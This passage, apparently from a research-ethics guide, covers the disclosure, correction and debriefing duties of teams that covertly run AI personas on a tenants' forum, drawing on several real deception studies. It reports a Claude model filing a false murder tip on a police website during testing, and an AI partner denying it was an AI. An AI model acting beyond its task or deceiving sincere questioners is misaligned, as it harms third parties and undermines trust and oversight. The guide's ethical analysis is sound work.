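| Distress | A member tells "Bob" that she can't sleep or eat since her eviction notice came | A person from the team takes over, helps her find support, and explains as soon as she can bear to hear it |
| A direct, sincere question | "Are you a real person? I need to know" | The persona stops replying and the team privately tells her the truth that day |
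| Growing attachment | A member writes to "Bob" every evening and suggests meeting | The team tells him before the next evening |
| Exposure by others | A journalist or member links several of the accounts | The team stops every persona and informs the whole forum that day |
| A consequential decision | A tenant plans to stop paying rent on Friday because it worked for "Bob" | The team tells him before Friday that the story is invented |

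Deciding when to tell a distressed member takes the most judgment. If the persona caused the distress, telling her the truth may help relieve it. If she is in crisis for some other reason, learning that her confidant is a program could immediately make things worse, and the team's first task is to put her in touch with a person. The team can then delay the explanation for her alone, as Standard 8.08 allows for humane reasons.

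Sincere questions are awkward for the forum study because unprompted accusations are its main outcome. But the team has its measurement as soon as a member asks, so it loses little by answering honestly. Suppose that 1.5% of the 400 members ask, the same rate at which clients of the Indian crisis helpline suspected AI. That is six people. If each has a 1% chance of exposing the study, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. People whose suspicions have just been confirmed are probably more likely than that to talk, and at 10% each, the chance rises to 47%. A team that finds this risk unacceptable is relying on its personas to mislead people who sincerely ask, and should choose another design.

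Attachment is easier to deal with early. The team could set a limit for disclosing in advance, such as five days of private messages or any suggestion of meeting, so that it doesn't have to judge how fond someone has become of "Bob". If many members reach the limit, the personas are too engaging and the team should stop the study.

An experiment can continue after a participant suspects that an agent is an AI. In February 2016, one of Goel's students publicly wondered whether Jill was a computer, and the experiment continued for more than two months. The forum team could likewise continue after one member voices a doubt, once it has answered any sincere question privately. It should stop when someone produces convincing evidence or when members begin accusing real people, because by then secrecy does little for the data and harms innocent members.

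A consequential decision usually has a deadline. Having another persona correct "Bob's" advice isn't enough, even though it would keep the study hidden, because the tenant can't weigh the two pieces of advice properly until he knows that Bob never had a landlord. If he has already persuaded his flatmate to stop paying rent too, the flatmate needs the warning just as urgently.

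## Protecting people who relied on those deceived

The flatmate in that last example has never visited the forum. "Bob" writes there that he got his landlord to fix the boiler by withholding rent. A member believes him and repeats the story at home, and his flatmate stops paying her share of the rent. When the landlord starts eviction proceedings, only the researchers know that the story was invented, and she has never heard of them.

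The story may also change as people repeat it. The member may leave out that he read it on a forum, and his flatmate has more reason to trust him than he had to trust a stranger. If he half suspected that "Bob" was a bot, he may not mention that either. Carlson (2020), in *Field Experiments and Behavioral Theories*, criticizes field experiments on methodological grounds because they disrupt real life and do not control how people behave in response. This applies here too, since a team that can't control what members do with a comment can't assume that its effects stop with the people who read it.

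In the forum study, 60 members pass a persona's claim to someone off the forum. The number of third parties who rely on a claim could be higher or lower than 60, since one member may tell a whole household and another may tell a parent who ignores it. If the 60 members tell 90 people in total and one in five acts on what they hear, 18 third parties have relied on a claim. Some people are affected without relying on a claim, such as the landlord who loses the rent.

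Participants, bystanders and reliant third parties need different information from the team. A participant needs to know whom they were talking to and what will happen to their data. A bystander needs to know which comments to disregard. The flatmate, a reliant third party, needs to know that the story is false before the rent is due, even though she never talked to a program and has no data in the study.

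### Why rules about subjects miss them

The flatmate isn't a subject under the Common Rule, so the waiver test leaves out the risk to her. The rule's definition can also exclude people who are much more directly involved in a study than she is. In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities sent websites emails that looked like questions from ordinary users about their rights under European and Californian privacy law. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, wrote on its website that Princeton's review board had decided it was not human subjects research. The study concerned websites' policies, and the emails did not ask for personally identifiable information. So even the people who opened the emails and worried about them were not subjects. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* criticises the label "not human subjects research", pointing out that a website may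 be a small one whose owner takes the email for a legal threat.

Political scientists have gone furthest in trying to close this gap. McDermott and Hatemi (2020), in *Ethics in Field Experimentation*, argue that some researchers have not recognised how their field experiments endanger people, including those outside the group they set out to manipulate. They were thinking of large interventions. The summary published by Brown University (2020), where McDermott works, mentions public elections and uprisings, and people "far outside the original study population". They propose a new ethical principle for research, "respect for wider communities". According to Lab Manager's *The Ethics of Scientific Field Trials*, they want professional associations, journals and research institutions to impose new requirements on experiments that affect entire populations.

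Their principle gives the forum team a reason to consider people it never studied, but it doesn't fit the flatmate's case well. An election experiment may affect millions of people slightly, whereas the forum study may cause one person to lose her home. A board that asked only whether the study endangered a community could approve it without considering her.

Whitfield (2019), in *Toward a Separate Ethics of Political Field Experiments*, argues that political scientists have wrongly copied their ethics from clinical research, and so overlook harm to political norms and institutions. An advice forum is a small institution, but outsiders rely on it whenever a member offers to ask there for them. These outsiders also lose something if members stop trusting one another, which many on r/ChangeMyView feared would happen.

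The American Political Science Association's (APSA) principles fit the flatmate's case better. APSA asked the committee that drafted them to consider "third party harms" among other risks.

Under the committee's version, APSA's *Principles of Ethics for Human Subjects Research and Guidance*, political scientists should consider the wellbeing of participants "and other people affected by their research". They are solely responsible for the effects on "other parties" and communities, and their obligations may go beyond what regulators require. APSA's council adopted the final text, *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, on 4 April 2020.

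The principles are not meant as a basis for sanctions and apply only to political scientists, but journals can give them some force. *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants*, written by editors, summarises them as asking authors to explain any deception and to report likely effects on participants and on broader political processes. Such a report comes far too late to warn a flatmate, but a team that expects to write one has a reason to keep track of what its personas claim.

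### Reaching the decision-maker in time

In an experiment by Max Weiss, the people who could have been harmed indirectly were patients. In October 2019, Idaho was seeking federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), invited public comments. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes how Weiss trained the language model GPT-2 on comments about similar plans in other states. Between 26 and 30 October, his program submitted 1,001 AI-written comments, 55.3% of the 1,810 that CMS received.

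Many of the comments opposed the plan, and some described invented experiences. One was written as if by a social worker with over 35 years of experience, and another as if by a diabetic parent afraid of losing coverage. If CMS had counted the comments, they could have affected a decision about the health insurance of people who never read them.

CMS staff probably could not have sorted the comments themselves. Weiss showed a sample to 108 people who had passed a test on more obvious examples. They labelled 31% of the AI comments as written by a bot, and 33% of the others. The agency therefore depended on Weiss to tell it which comments to ignore.

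He had prepared for this by ending every comment with one of ten three-character tags. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told CMS about the experiment and withdrew all 1,001 comments. He supplied the tags and a list of his comments with their times and reference numbers. He also listed the 809 comments that were not his, so the agency would not discard genuine ones.

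This worked because one agency held all the comments and had not yet made its decision. It protected other readers less completely, because the comments were public for up to nine days and a journalist or campaigner who downloaded them in that time may never have received a correction. Weiss could have shortened this period by telling the agency on 30 October, when his program finished.

A false tip to the police in 2026 took much longer to come to light. It was submitted unintentionally during testing, not as part of an experiment on whether people can detect AI. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

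*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September. Landymore says the company told the police on 8 October, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives 7 October, which is consistent with Fortune's account. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

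The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But if the tip had reached detectives, it could have misdirected an investigation and raised a family's hopes, and it might have brought suspicion on an innocent person.

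The warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic took 72 of those days to notice what Claude had done. A promise to report false claims promptly is of little use unless someone reads what the system sends.

### When checking the claim does the damage

A false claim can do harm before anyone makes a decision based on it, because people have to take it seriously. Francis Flynn, a business professor at Columbia University, wrote to 240 New York restaurants to see how they handled complaints. He claimed to have had food poisoning after an anniversary dinner with his wife. Times Higher Education reports that restaurants drilled their kitchen staff in food handling and checked reservations, orders and suppliers. Flynn had not said when he ate there or what he ordered, so they had little to check his story against.

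The letters went to the restaurants, but cooks and suppliers came under suspicion. A correction could end the search, but it could not restore the lost hours or undo the worry. If each restaurant spent five hours of staff time on its letter, Flynn's study took 1,200 hours in total.

Six restaurateurs sued Columbia for $100 million, according to Just Food. StudyBuddy Pro's *164 Mulberry Street Corp. v. Columbia University* lists managers and employees among those who brought claims, and says Columbia had not known about the study and had no policies for research of this kind. In 2004, a New York appeals court ruled that the restaurateurs had valid grounds to sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, among other things, according to Mondaq's *Subjects of professor's ill-conceived research project can pursue claims*. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide who was right.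 Still, restaurant employees who sue over a false letter don't have to show that they were research subjects.

The Princeton-Radboud emails, which asked for an answer within 45 days, caused similar trouble. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the wording made some recipients fear regulators or lawsuits. A privacy lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) said many businesses would have to pay outside counsel to work out a reply.

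Mayer's team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021. Mayer apologised, and before the end of the month the team began sending recipients a message that identified the study and advised them to disregard the earlier email. A site owner who had received the original email in mid-December had until late January to answer, so an owner who read the correction before paying a lawyer could still avoid the fee.

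But corrections can mislead people too. Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* suggests that the study may have made it harder for real people to exercise their privacy rights. An owner who learns that one request was fake may well ignore a later request from a real customer who wants her data. Mayer reduced this risk by listing the web domains the team had used, much as Weiss did by identifying the genuine comments.

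Excessive correction could have done more harm in the Linux case. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system, and its users rely on volunteer and professional maintainers to check each proposed code change, or *patch*. In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers submitted patches under false identities to see whether maintainers would catch deliberate flaws. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports five patches from two accounts. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the flawed code reached the main kernel, so it did not harm users.

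The maintainers had much more to do. After further suspicious patches arrived in April 2021, one maintainer banned the university from contributing. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that the university had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, compared with five deceptive patches. Developers began reverting the university's earlier patches, and the project's advisory board organised a review of them. Most of those patches were made in good faith, and reverting a genuine fix puts the bug back into software that other people use.

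The advisory board asked the researchers for a complete account of the flawed patches. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for the "concerns and extra work" and pointed out that the board's report had missed an email address from which a visiting student had sent four patches. A full list of email addresses, kept from the start, would have spared the maintainers some of the work of tracing the patches.

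### A procedure for the forum team

These cases suggest six steps for the tenants' forum:

1. Before the study starts, the team bars its personas from making false claims that could cost someone a home, a job, their health or a lot of money. This includes invented experiences. "Bob" can complain about a draughty window, and members will have just as good a chance of noticing that he is an AI.
2. The team logs every comment, with its time, thread and account, and marks which statements are invented. If one in five of the 600 comments contains something a tenant could act on, there are 120 to check. At five minutes each, this takes a housing adviser ten hours.
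3. Whoever reads the replies each day also looks for signs that a claim is travelling, such as "I'll tell my sister". The debriefing message asks members whether they passed anything on.
4. The team ranks the claims by how serious the harm could be and how long it will remain possible to prevent.
5. If a serious harm is still preventable, the team warns the member that day, even if this exposes the study. If the harm has already happened, the team offers help, such as an appointment with the housing adviser.
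6. Everyone else gets a short correction that they can forward without having to explain the whole experiment.

Suppose the team skips the first step for personal stories, and the adviser checks only what the personas write about the law. The 60 members then pass on the following:

| What the member passes on | Members | What the listener might do | Can it be undone? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
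| "Bob" withheld rent and won | 4 | Stop paying rent | Usually, until the landlord goes to court | Warns the member the same day |
| A named letting agent cheated a persona | 6 | Turn down a flat, or accuse the agent | Partly | Warns the member within two days and corrects the thread |
| Accurate advice about deposits, with an invented story attached | 20 | Write to the landlord in time | No need | Confirms the advice and withdraws the story |
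| Tips about mould, noise or moving house | 30 | Buy a dehumidifier | Yes | Includes a correction in the general debriefing |

Because of the 20 members in the third row, the team should not tell everyone to disregard everything a persona wrote. A tenant who ignores the correct deadline for reclaiming a deposit because it came from "Bob" could lose money because of the correction.

The first step would have prevented the ten most worrying cases with almost no harm to the research. It is hard to apply strictly because a language model can produce claims the team didn't plan. A person should therefore approve each comment before it appears, as the Reddit researchers said they did. Their review for harm still let through a comment from an invented abuse survivor, so the reviewer also needs a written list of barred claims.

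### The limits of tracing

The team will not find most of the 60. Suppose that 48 of them replied to a persona and the other 12 only read its comments. Eight of the 48 mention on the forum that they passed a claim on, and the daily reader spots them. The team asks the remaining 40 in its debriefing message. If they answer at the same rate as the rest of the 400, of whom 90 reply, the team hears from nine. It has then found 17 of the 60.

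That leaves 43 members. If the four who repeated the story about withholding rent are no easier to find than the others, about three of them are among the 43.

The forwardable correction reaches some of the people whom tracing misses. Of the 43 members, 31 have received a private message. If 70% of them open it and half of those pass the correction on, it gets through in

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

or 35% of cases, which is about 11 of the 31. If the flatmate has told her brother and passes corrections on at the same rate, his chance of hearing is about 18%. The 12 bystanders may see only the moderators' notice. These rates are guesses, but any chain of this kind loses people at each step. False stories lose people too, of course, though a story about beating a landlord is more fun to repeat than an admission that it came from a program.

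In nearly every case, I would avoid asking members for the names and phone numbers of everyone they told. The relatives have not agreed to give a university their details, and a call from a researcher could reveal that someone had discussed their rent arrears online. In Europe, collecting personal data from a third party also brings duties to inform the people concerned. When a patient's partners may need a test, sexual health clinics often begin by asking the patient to tell them. Members can usually tell their relatives themselves, and they know whether each one would prefer a call or a text.

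A team should make an exception if someone is about to suffer serious harm and the member can't or won't warn them. Even then, the team should collect only the information it needs to deliver the warning, keep that information out of the research data and delete it afterwards. Often the team won't have a name, so it should also attach a correction to the original comment, where anyone who checks the story again will find it.

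### If nobody debriefs the participants

A review board's permission not to debrief participants doesn't settle what a team owes everyone else. The board was deciding what to tell participants, and may never have considered a flatmate who relied on one of them. The usual reasons for silence don't apply to her either, since she wasn't in a conversation that could embarrass her and nobody plans to study her again.

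The team is partly responsible when a member repeats the story to others. He could have checked it first, which reduces the team's share of the blame. But he relied on a falsehood that the team supplied, and he can't correct it while the team keeps the truth to itself. A team that has invited tenants to trade advice should also expect them to use it at home.

The team's duty covers only reliance it could foresee and harm it has some chance of preventing. If a member tells her sister that "Bob" keeps a bicycle in his hallway, the team does not need to contact the sister.

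Sometimes a team can protect third parties without debriefing anyone. In an audit study, an employer may offer an interview to a fictitious applicant and turn away a real one. The researchers can decline the offer immediately, without mentioning the study, so the employer can call someone else. Similarly, a team that sent AI-written comments to a public consultation can withdraw them through the agency without tracking down every employee who read one.

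On the forum, protecting people without revealing the study is harder. The team could ask the housing adviser to post a general warning about withholding rent, but the flatmate has heard that doing so worked for another tenant and may decide to take the risk. She needs to know that no such tenant existed. Once the team tells her, the member who repeated the story will want to know how the team knows, and the team can't hide the study from him without deceiving him again.

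Sommers and Miller's test lets a team stay silent only if its deception is innocuous, so such a case should rarely arise. If someone is about to lose her home because of a persona's story, the deception was not innocuous, and the team may no longer stay silent with the participants either.

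## Writing and delivering the debriefing

On day 45, the forum team has to send 400 private messages and publish a notice. *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments* (Zong, 2018) lists what debriefings usually cover: what the researchers studied, how they deceived people, why they did not ask for consent, their methods and results, how to opt out, and where to find help. After a study with AI personas, people also need to know which account was an AI, which of their exchanges it took part in, and which of its claims and stories were false.

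### Whether debriefing corrects false beliefs

Review boards often require a debriefing because they assume it undoes the effects of false information. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (Clayton, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption. In one experiment, misinformation about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with unrelated content. Among people who received a standard debriefing before answering, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than with unrelated content. This reduction was not statistically significant, so the standard debriefing may not have helped at all. It worked better on trivial myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

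Clayton and colleagues then tried a stronger debriefing. Immediately after measuring participants' beliefs, they showed them a detailed fact-check and made them click "I affirm" beside a statement that they had seen false information for research. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, this improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The researchers can't say which part of the stronger debriefing caused the improvement, and some people may simply have repeated the answer they had just affirmed.

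The effects of a detailed correction can also last. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories about COVID-19 and debriefing them in detail. False memories and beliefs had declined, and the stories' small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. The researchers debriefed everyone because they did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Without an undebriefed group for comparison, ordinary forgetting may explain part of the decline. Only 37% of those who completed the original study took part in the follow-up, and they may have read the debriefing more carefully than the rest.

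*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the forum study. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, which argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information, and had them confirm that they understood. A second AI with the full transcript rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

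Costello and colleagues measured belief right after the correction, so their results don't show how long its effect lasts. They also found that an AI told to use only accurate information still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points, apparently by selecting true facts and leaving out context. A team that corrects only false sentences would miss these omissions. If the forum personas often mentioned a tenant's legal right to withhold rent but rarely the risk of eviction, the debriefing should explain that risk, even if every sentence about the law was true.

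### Beliefs and feelings that remain

People can go on believing something after they learn that the evidence for it was invented. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, in which researchers told participants that they had succeeded or failed at an unfamiliar task, then explained that the results had been random. After this standard debriefing, both participants and observers kept much of their first impression of the participants' ability. When the researchers also explained how impressions persist, this generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

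One likely reason is that people come up with their own explanations. A tenant who hears that "Bob" got his boiler repaired by withholding rent may reason that landlords hate losing income. That reasoning still sounds sensible after she learns that "Bob" was a program, so the team should warn her about this effect. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* supports both giving such warnings and presenting arguments for the opposite view. The study first used invented case studies of two firefighters to suggest that people who take risks do better in that job.

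Correcting a participant's false belief does not necessarily improve their mood. In doctoral research by Miketta, people felt worse after simulated players excluded them from a virtual ball game. A type of debriefing reputed to be especially effective did not change this, and the after-effects lasted several hours. The forum team should therefore offer participants a conversation with a person and not assume that someone who understands the explanation feels fine.

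In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) debriefed people who had spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, unaware that one was an AI. One participant had briefly suspected the AI and asked about it, but believed its denial. After the debriefing, this person wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers reported no adverse events, but the study had only 22 participants, who had all agreed to talk to strangers for research.

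When Gressel and colleagues revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 people correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, because people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Forum members may likewise feel they should have known, so the team should tell them that the signs usually look clearer afterwards.

### What carries over to unwitting people

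Enrolled participants are already at a screen when the study ends, so researchers can make them click a button before they leave. But forum members may get the debriefing message weeks after talking to "Bob" and can ignore it. Participants in the conspiracy experiments also knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form had warned them that its information might be inaccurate.

Another problem is that the team is asking people to believe it just after admitting that it deceived them. Members may trust a housing adviser more, so the adviser should sign the correction about rent. A chat with a second AI worked well in the conspiracy experiments, but a member who is upset about having confided in a program should talk to a person unless she asks for a program.

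The advice to correct specific claims and explain why they may still feel true probably also applies to people who didn't know they were in an experiment. But the effects may not be as large, because nobody has shown that a private message to strangers corrects beliefs as well as a debriefing screen that participants have to view.

### A model message

Suppose the study ran from 1 March to 11 April. A member who had talked to "Bob" about rent and deposits could receive this on 14 April:

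> **"Bob" was an AI account in a university study**
>
> We are researchers at [university]. From 1 March to 11 April, we ran ten AI accounts on this forum to find out whether members would notice them. You replied to one of them, "Bob", on 9 and 14 March, in "Boiler broken again" and "Deposit not returned".
>
> **A program invented Bob's story about getting his landlord to repair a boiler by withholding rent.** Withholding rent can get you evicted. If you have stopped paying, or told anyone else the story, please call our housing adviser, [name], today on [number]. The deadline Bob gave you for reclaiming a deposit was correct.
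>
> You may have thought of your own reasons why his story made sense. Those reasons can make it still feel true, so please talk them over with the adviser too.
>
> We did not ask you beforehand because people who expect AI look out for it. A university review board approved the study. If you still think we were wrong, you can tell us.
>
> Hardly anyone could tell our accounts from people, even if the signs seem obvious now. The other member we asked you about in the survey was not one of our accounts.
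>
> We hold your replies to Bob and your survey answers. If you want us to delete them, reply DELETE by 14 May. You don't have to give a reason.
>
> For questions or complaints, call [name] on [number], or the review board on [number]. You can check that this message is genuine in the moderators' post at the top of the forum. We will never ask for your password.

The warning about rent comes before the reasons for the study because some people will read only the first few lines. The team can't rule out that someone else runs AI accounts on the forum, so it writes that the other member "was not one of our accounts" instead of saying that the member is human.

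Software can fill in the dates and threads from the team's log of comments. If each of the ten personas told about five stories that need correcting, the team has to write about 50 short corrections, and the software can insert the ones for the stories each member saw. A person should still check every message that mentions rent, eviction or health before it goes out.

### A notice for bystanders

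The 5,000 or so bystanders need less detail, and the team can't put anyone's private exchanges in a public notice. The moderators could post this:

> Ten accounts on this forum were AI: [list]. Researchers at [university] ran them from 1 March to 11 April to find out whether members would notice. The moderators agreed to the study. The researchers ran no other accounts here, so please don't accuse other members of being part of it. A program invented everything these accounts told you about their own lives, including the story about Bob, the tenant who got his boiler repaired by withholding rent. Withholding rent can get you evicted. A housing adviser checked the legal information before the accounts posted it. If you repeated the story about rent, you can forward this: "The tenant who withheld rent and won was made up. Please get advice before you stop paying." The researchers have written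 privately to everyone who replied to these accounts. If you replied but haven't received a message, or if you have a question, you can call [name] on [number]. Please don't look up what other members told the accounts.

### Whether people read the message

After the 2018 thesis, Zong and J. Nathan Matias, who had advised it, built Bartleby, free software that automates debriefing for large online studies. It sends participants a short message with a link. They log in with their Reddit or Twitter account to see what data the researchers hold about them, and can tick a box to opt out. Anyone else who logs in learns that they were not in the study. Facebook's users could not find this out after the emotion study.

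Zong and Matias used Bartleby after an observational study of how copyright notices affected people's activity on Twitter and after an experiment with first-time commenters in a feminist forum on Reddit.

| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts chosen for debriefing | 4,766 | 1,342 |
| Accounts successfully contacted | 3,631 (76%) | 1,177 (88%) |
| People who logged in | 3 (0.08% of those contacted) | 10 (0.85%) |
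| People who opted out | 1 (0.03%) | 3 (0.25%) |

At the Reddit rate, only three or four of the 400 forum members would follow a link to an explanation. People who had talked to "Bob" for weeks would probably be more curious than the participants in these two studies, neither of which used AI personas. But the figures are still a strong reason to put the whole explanation in the message and to let people withdraw by replying. On Reddit, 22 people replied to the message, more than twice as many as logged in. Many of them addressed the forum's moderators, whom they did not distinguish from the researchers, so a team should make clear who is writing.

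The low opt-out rates don't show that people approved of the studies. Of the 13 people who logged in, four opted out, although people who wanted to leave had more reason to log in. Twitter may also have filtered out some messages because they looked automated. Zong and Matias argue that offering a choice protects people's autonomy even if nobody uses it. But they accept that someone who never saw the offer is in much the same position as someone who was never offered a choice.

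Payment may not solve the problem. When Zong tried to recruit Twitter users who had received copyright notices to evaluate an earlier debriefing page, few responded, even though the study offered compensation.

### Choosing channels

No single channel reaches everyone, so the team needs several.

| Channel | Whom it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private message | Members who replied to a persona | They may not open it, or may take it for a scam |
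| Moderators' post | Active members, including bystanders | Members who have stopped visiting won't see it |
| Label on each comment | Anyone who opens the thread, including people who arrive from a search engine | Someone who read the comment last month may never return |
| Notice on the persona's profile | Anyone who looks up the account | Few people do, and it may vanish if the platform suspends the account |
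| Public page | Former members and reliant third parties | They need to know that it exists |

Krafft, Macy and Pentland (2016), in *Bots as Virtual Confederates*, compared bots in field experiments to confederates, the people who secretly work for the researcher in a psychology experiment. They suggested the profile notice, and thought that announcing the deception on the bot's profile afterwards might be enough to debrief people in many cases. This is reasonable for the bots they had in mind, which would do ordinary things such as upvoting posts, on sites where bots were already common. They also advised against bots that misrepresent facts or become "unduly personal", which "Bob" did for six weeks, and a profile notice is far too little for people who believed his stories.

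The profile notice can also help members trust the debriefing message. An unexpected message about a secret study, with a link and a request to log in, looks like phishing, and a careful member might delete it. Only someone who controls "Bob's" account can edit his profile, so a notice there is good evidence that the message is genuine. The moderators' post should name the account that sends the messages, and members should be able to find the team's phone number on the university's own website. The forum's administrators also need to exempt that account from spam filters, since 400 similar messages in an hour look like spam.

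If a public page lets people check whether they were involved by entering any username, a landlord could look up his tenant. Bartleby prevents this by making people log in through the platform. If a small forum has no such login, the team could put a personal code in each private message and require it on the page.

#### Deleted and suspended accounts

About six of the 400 members will have left the forum before the team can write to them. Online studies have often failed to debrief such people. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* examined 42 published studies that deceived participants online and found no sign that any had made sure dropouts were debriefed. Every study author who answered questions for the paper confirmed that dropouts had not been debriefed.

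The forum team can still reach some former members through the public page. It should delete the data of anyone it cannot contact, because they never had the chance to withdraw. This would remove 1.5% of participants from the forum study, but it would have removed 24% from the Twitter study, enough to distort the results. A team should therefore decide on its policy beforehand and report how many people it removed.

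If a platform suspends a persona, its comments may disappear, and members may no longer be able to see what they replied to. The team should keep its own copy of each exchange and send it to members who ask. The notice should also list suspended accounts, because people may have talked to them before the suspension.

#### Keeping or removing the comments

Moderators can replace the text of false stories with a correction and a link to the original in a labelled archive. This avoids the choice r/ChangeMyView faced between leaving the comments up and removing them. Accurate advice can stay in the thread with a label. The label should go at the start of the comment's text, because a badge beside the username may not appear in search results or screenshots. It could read: "An AI wrote this for a university study. The personal story is invented. A housing adviser checked the deadline."

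Labels draw attention to "Bob", and his profile may list every thread he took part in, so the administrators should keep the notice on the profile but hide his comment history. They should also help members delete their own replies, and the team should then remove those replies from the archive.

### What withdrawal can mean

The team should tell each member exactly what it can delete, because information about her may be in several places:

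- **The research data.** The team can delete her replies and survey answers. It should keep a separate record for each person until the deadline, because it can't remove one person from a total such as "120 of 400".
- **"Bob's" messages.** If he wrote that he was sorry to hear about her panic attacks, deleting only her side of the conversation leaves the confidence in the data. The team has to delete the parts of his messages that repeat what she told him.
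- **The AI company's records.** If the personas use a commercial language model, the company has received her messages and may keep copies for a time. The team should check the company's terms before the study and tell members about anything it can't delete.
- **The forum.** The team can remove her comments from its dataset, but not from search engines or other people's copies.

Bartleby overwrites the data of people who opt out and records that they opted out, so that researchers don't contact them or analyse their data again. Everyone who used Bartleby did so within a few days of getting the message. This suggests that 30 days is long enough to opt out for members who read the message, though the team should send a reminder after a week to those who haven't opened it.

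Some members will want to withdraw without telling the team who they are. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes a method in which researchers email each participant a random code for withdrawing. They store the codes with the data but never with the email addresses. The forum team could put a code in each private message. A member who loses the message would also lose the code, so the team should still let members withdraw by replying DELETE until the deadline.

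### Checking whether the debriefing worked

The team should first try the message on about 20 volunteers from a similar forum. The volunteers can read a few of "Bob's" comments, then the message, and say whether "Bob" was a person and whether withholding rent got his boiler repaired. If several get either answer wrong, the team should rewrite the message. The team can also compare wordings with these volunteers, which is better than running another experiment on members who have just learned about the first.

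After the messages go out, it can check five things:

| What to check | How | What to do if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Count messages delivered and, if the forum records it, opened | Send a reminder, then ask the moderators to help |
| Comprehension | Ask members who are willing what "Bob" was and what the team holds about them | Clarify the message and the public notice |
| Remaining false beliefs | Ask again a week later what they think of "Bob's" claims | Have the housing adviser contact them |
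| Distress | Read the replies, log the calls, and ask how people are a day and a week later | Offer a conversation or a referral |
| Withdrawals | Count them and note any reasons | Look for a common complaint |

Delivery may matter more than wording. Suppose the message reaches 394 members, 70% open it, and it corrects the false beliefs of 90% of those who do. Then it works for

394 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 248

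members. If the team had used a weaker wording that worked for only 80% of readers, it would have lost about 28 of them. If a reminder raises the share who open the message from 70% to 85%, it gains about 53. These rates are invented, but a team that spends weeks on the text and sends it only once has probably made a mistake.

The team should interpret the follow-up a week later cautiously. If 60 members answer and nine still think withholding rent worked for a real tenant, that is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 26%. The share could be higher among those who don't answer, since some won't have read the message. The team should also ask whether members are now more suspicious of real neighbours. Greene and Murphy's participants became less willing to believe new fake stories after their debriefing, but on a forum, people who become warier can easily start to distrust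 genuine members too.

Zong warns against trying to minimise or maximise the opt-out rate, because it should depend on a study's risks and benefits. If 40 of the 400 members withdraw after reading a clear message, the debriefing may have worked better than one after which nobody withdraws. But if most of those 40 had confided in a persona, the team has learned that its personas led people to confide in them, and it should report this to the review board before anyone repeats the study.
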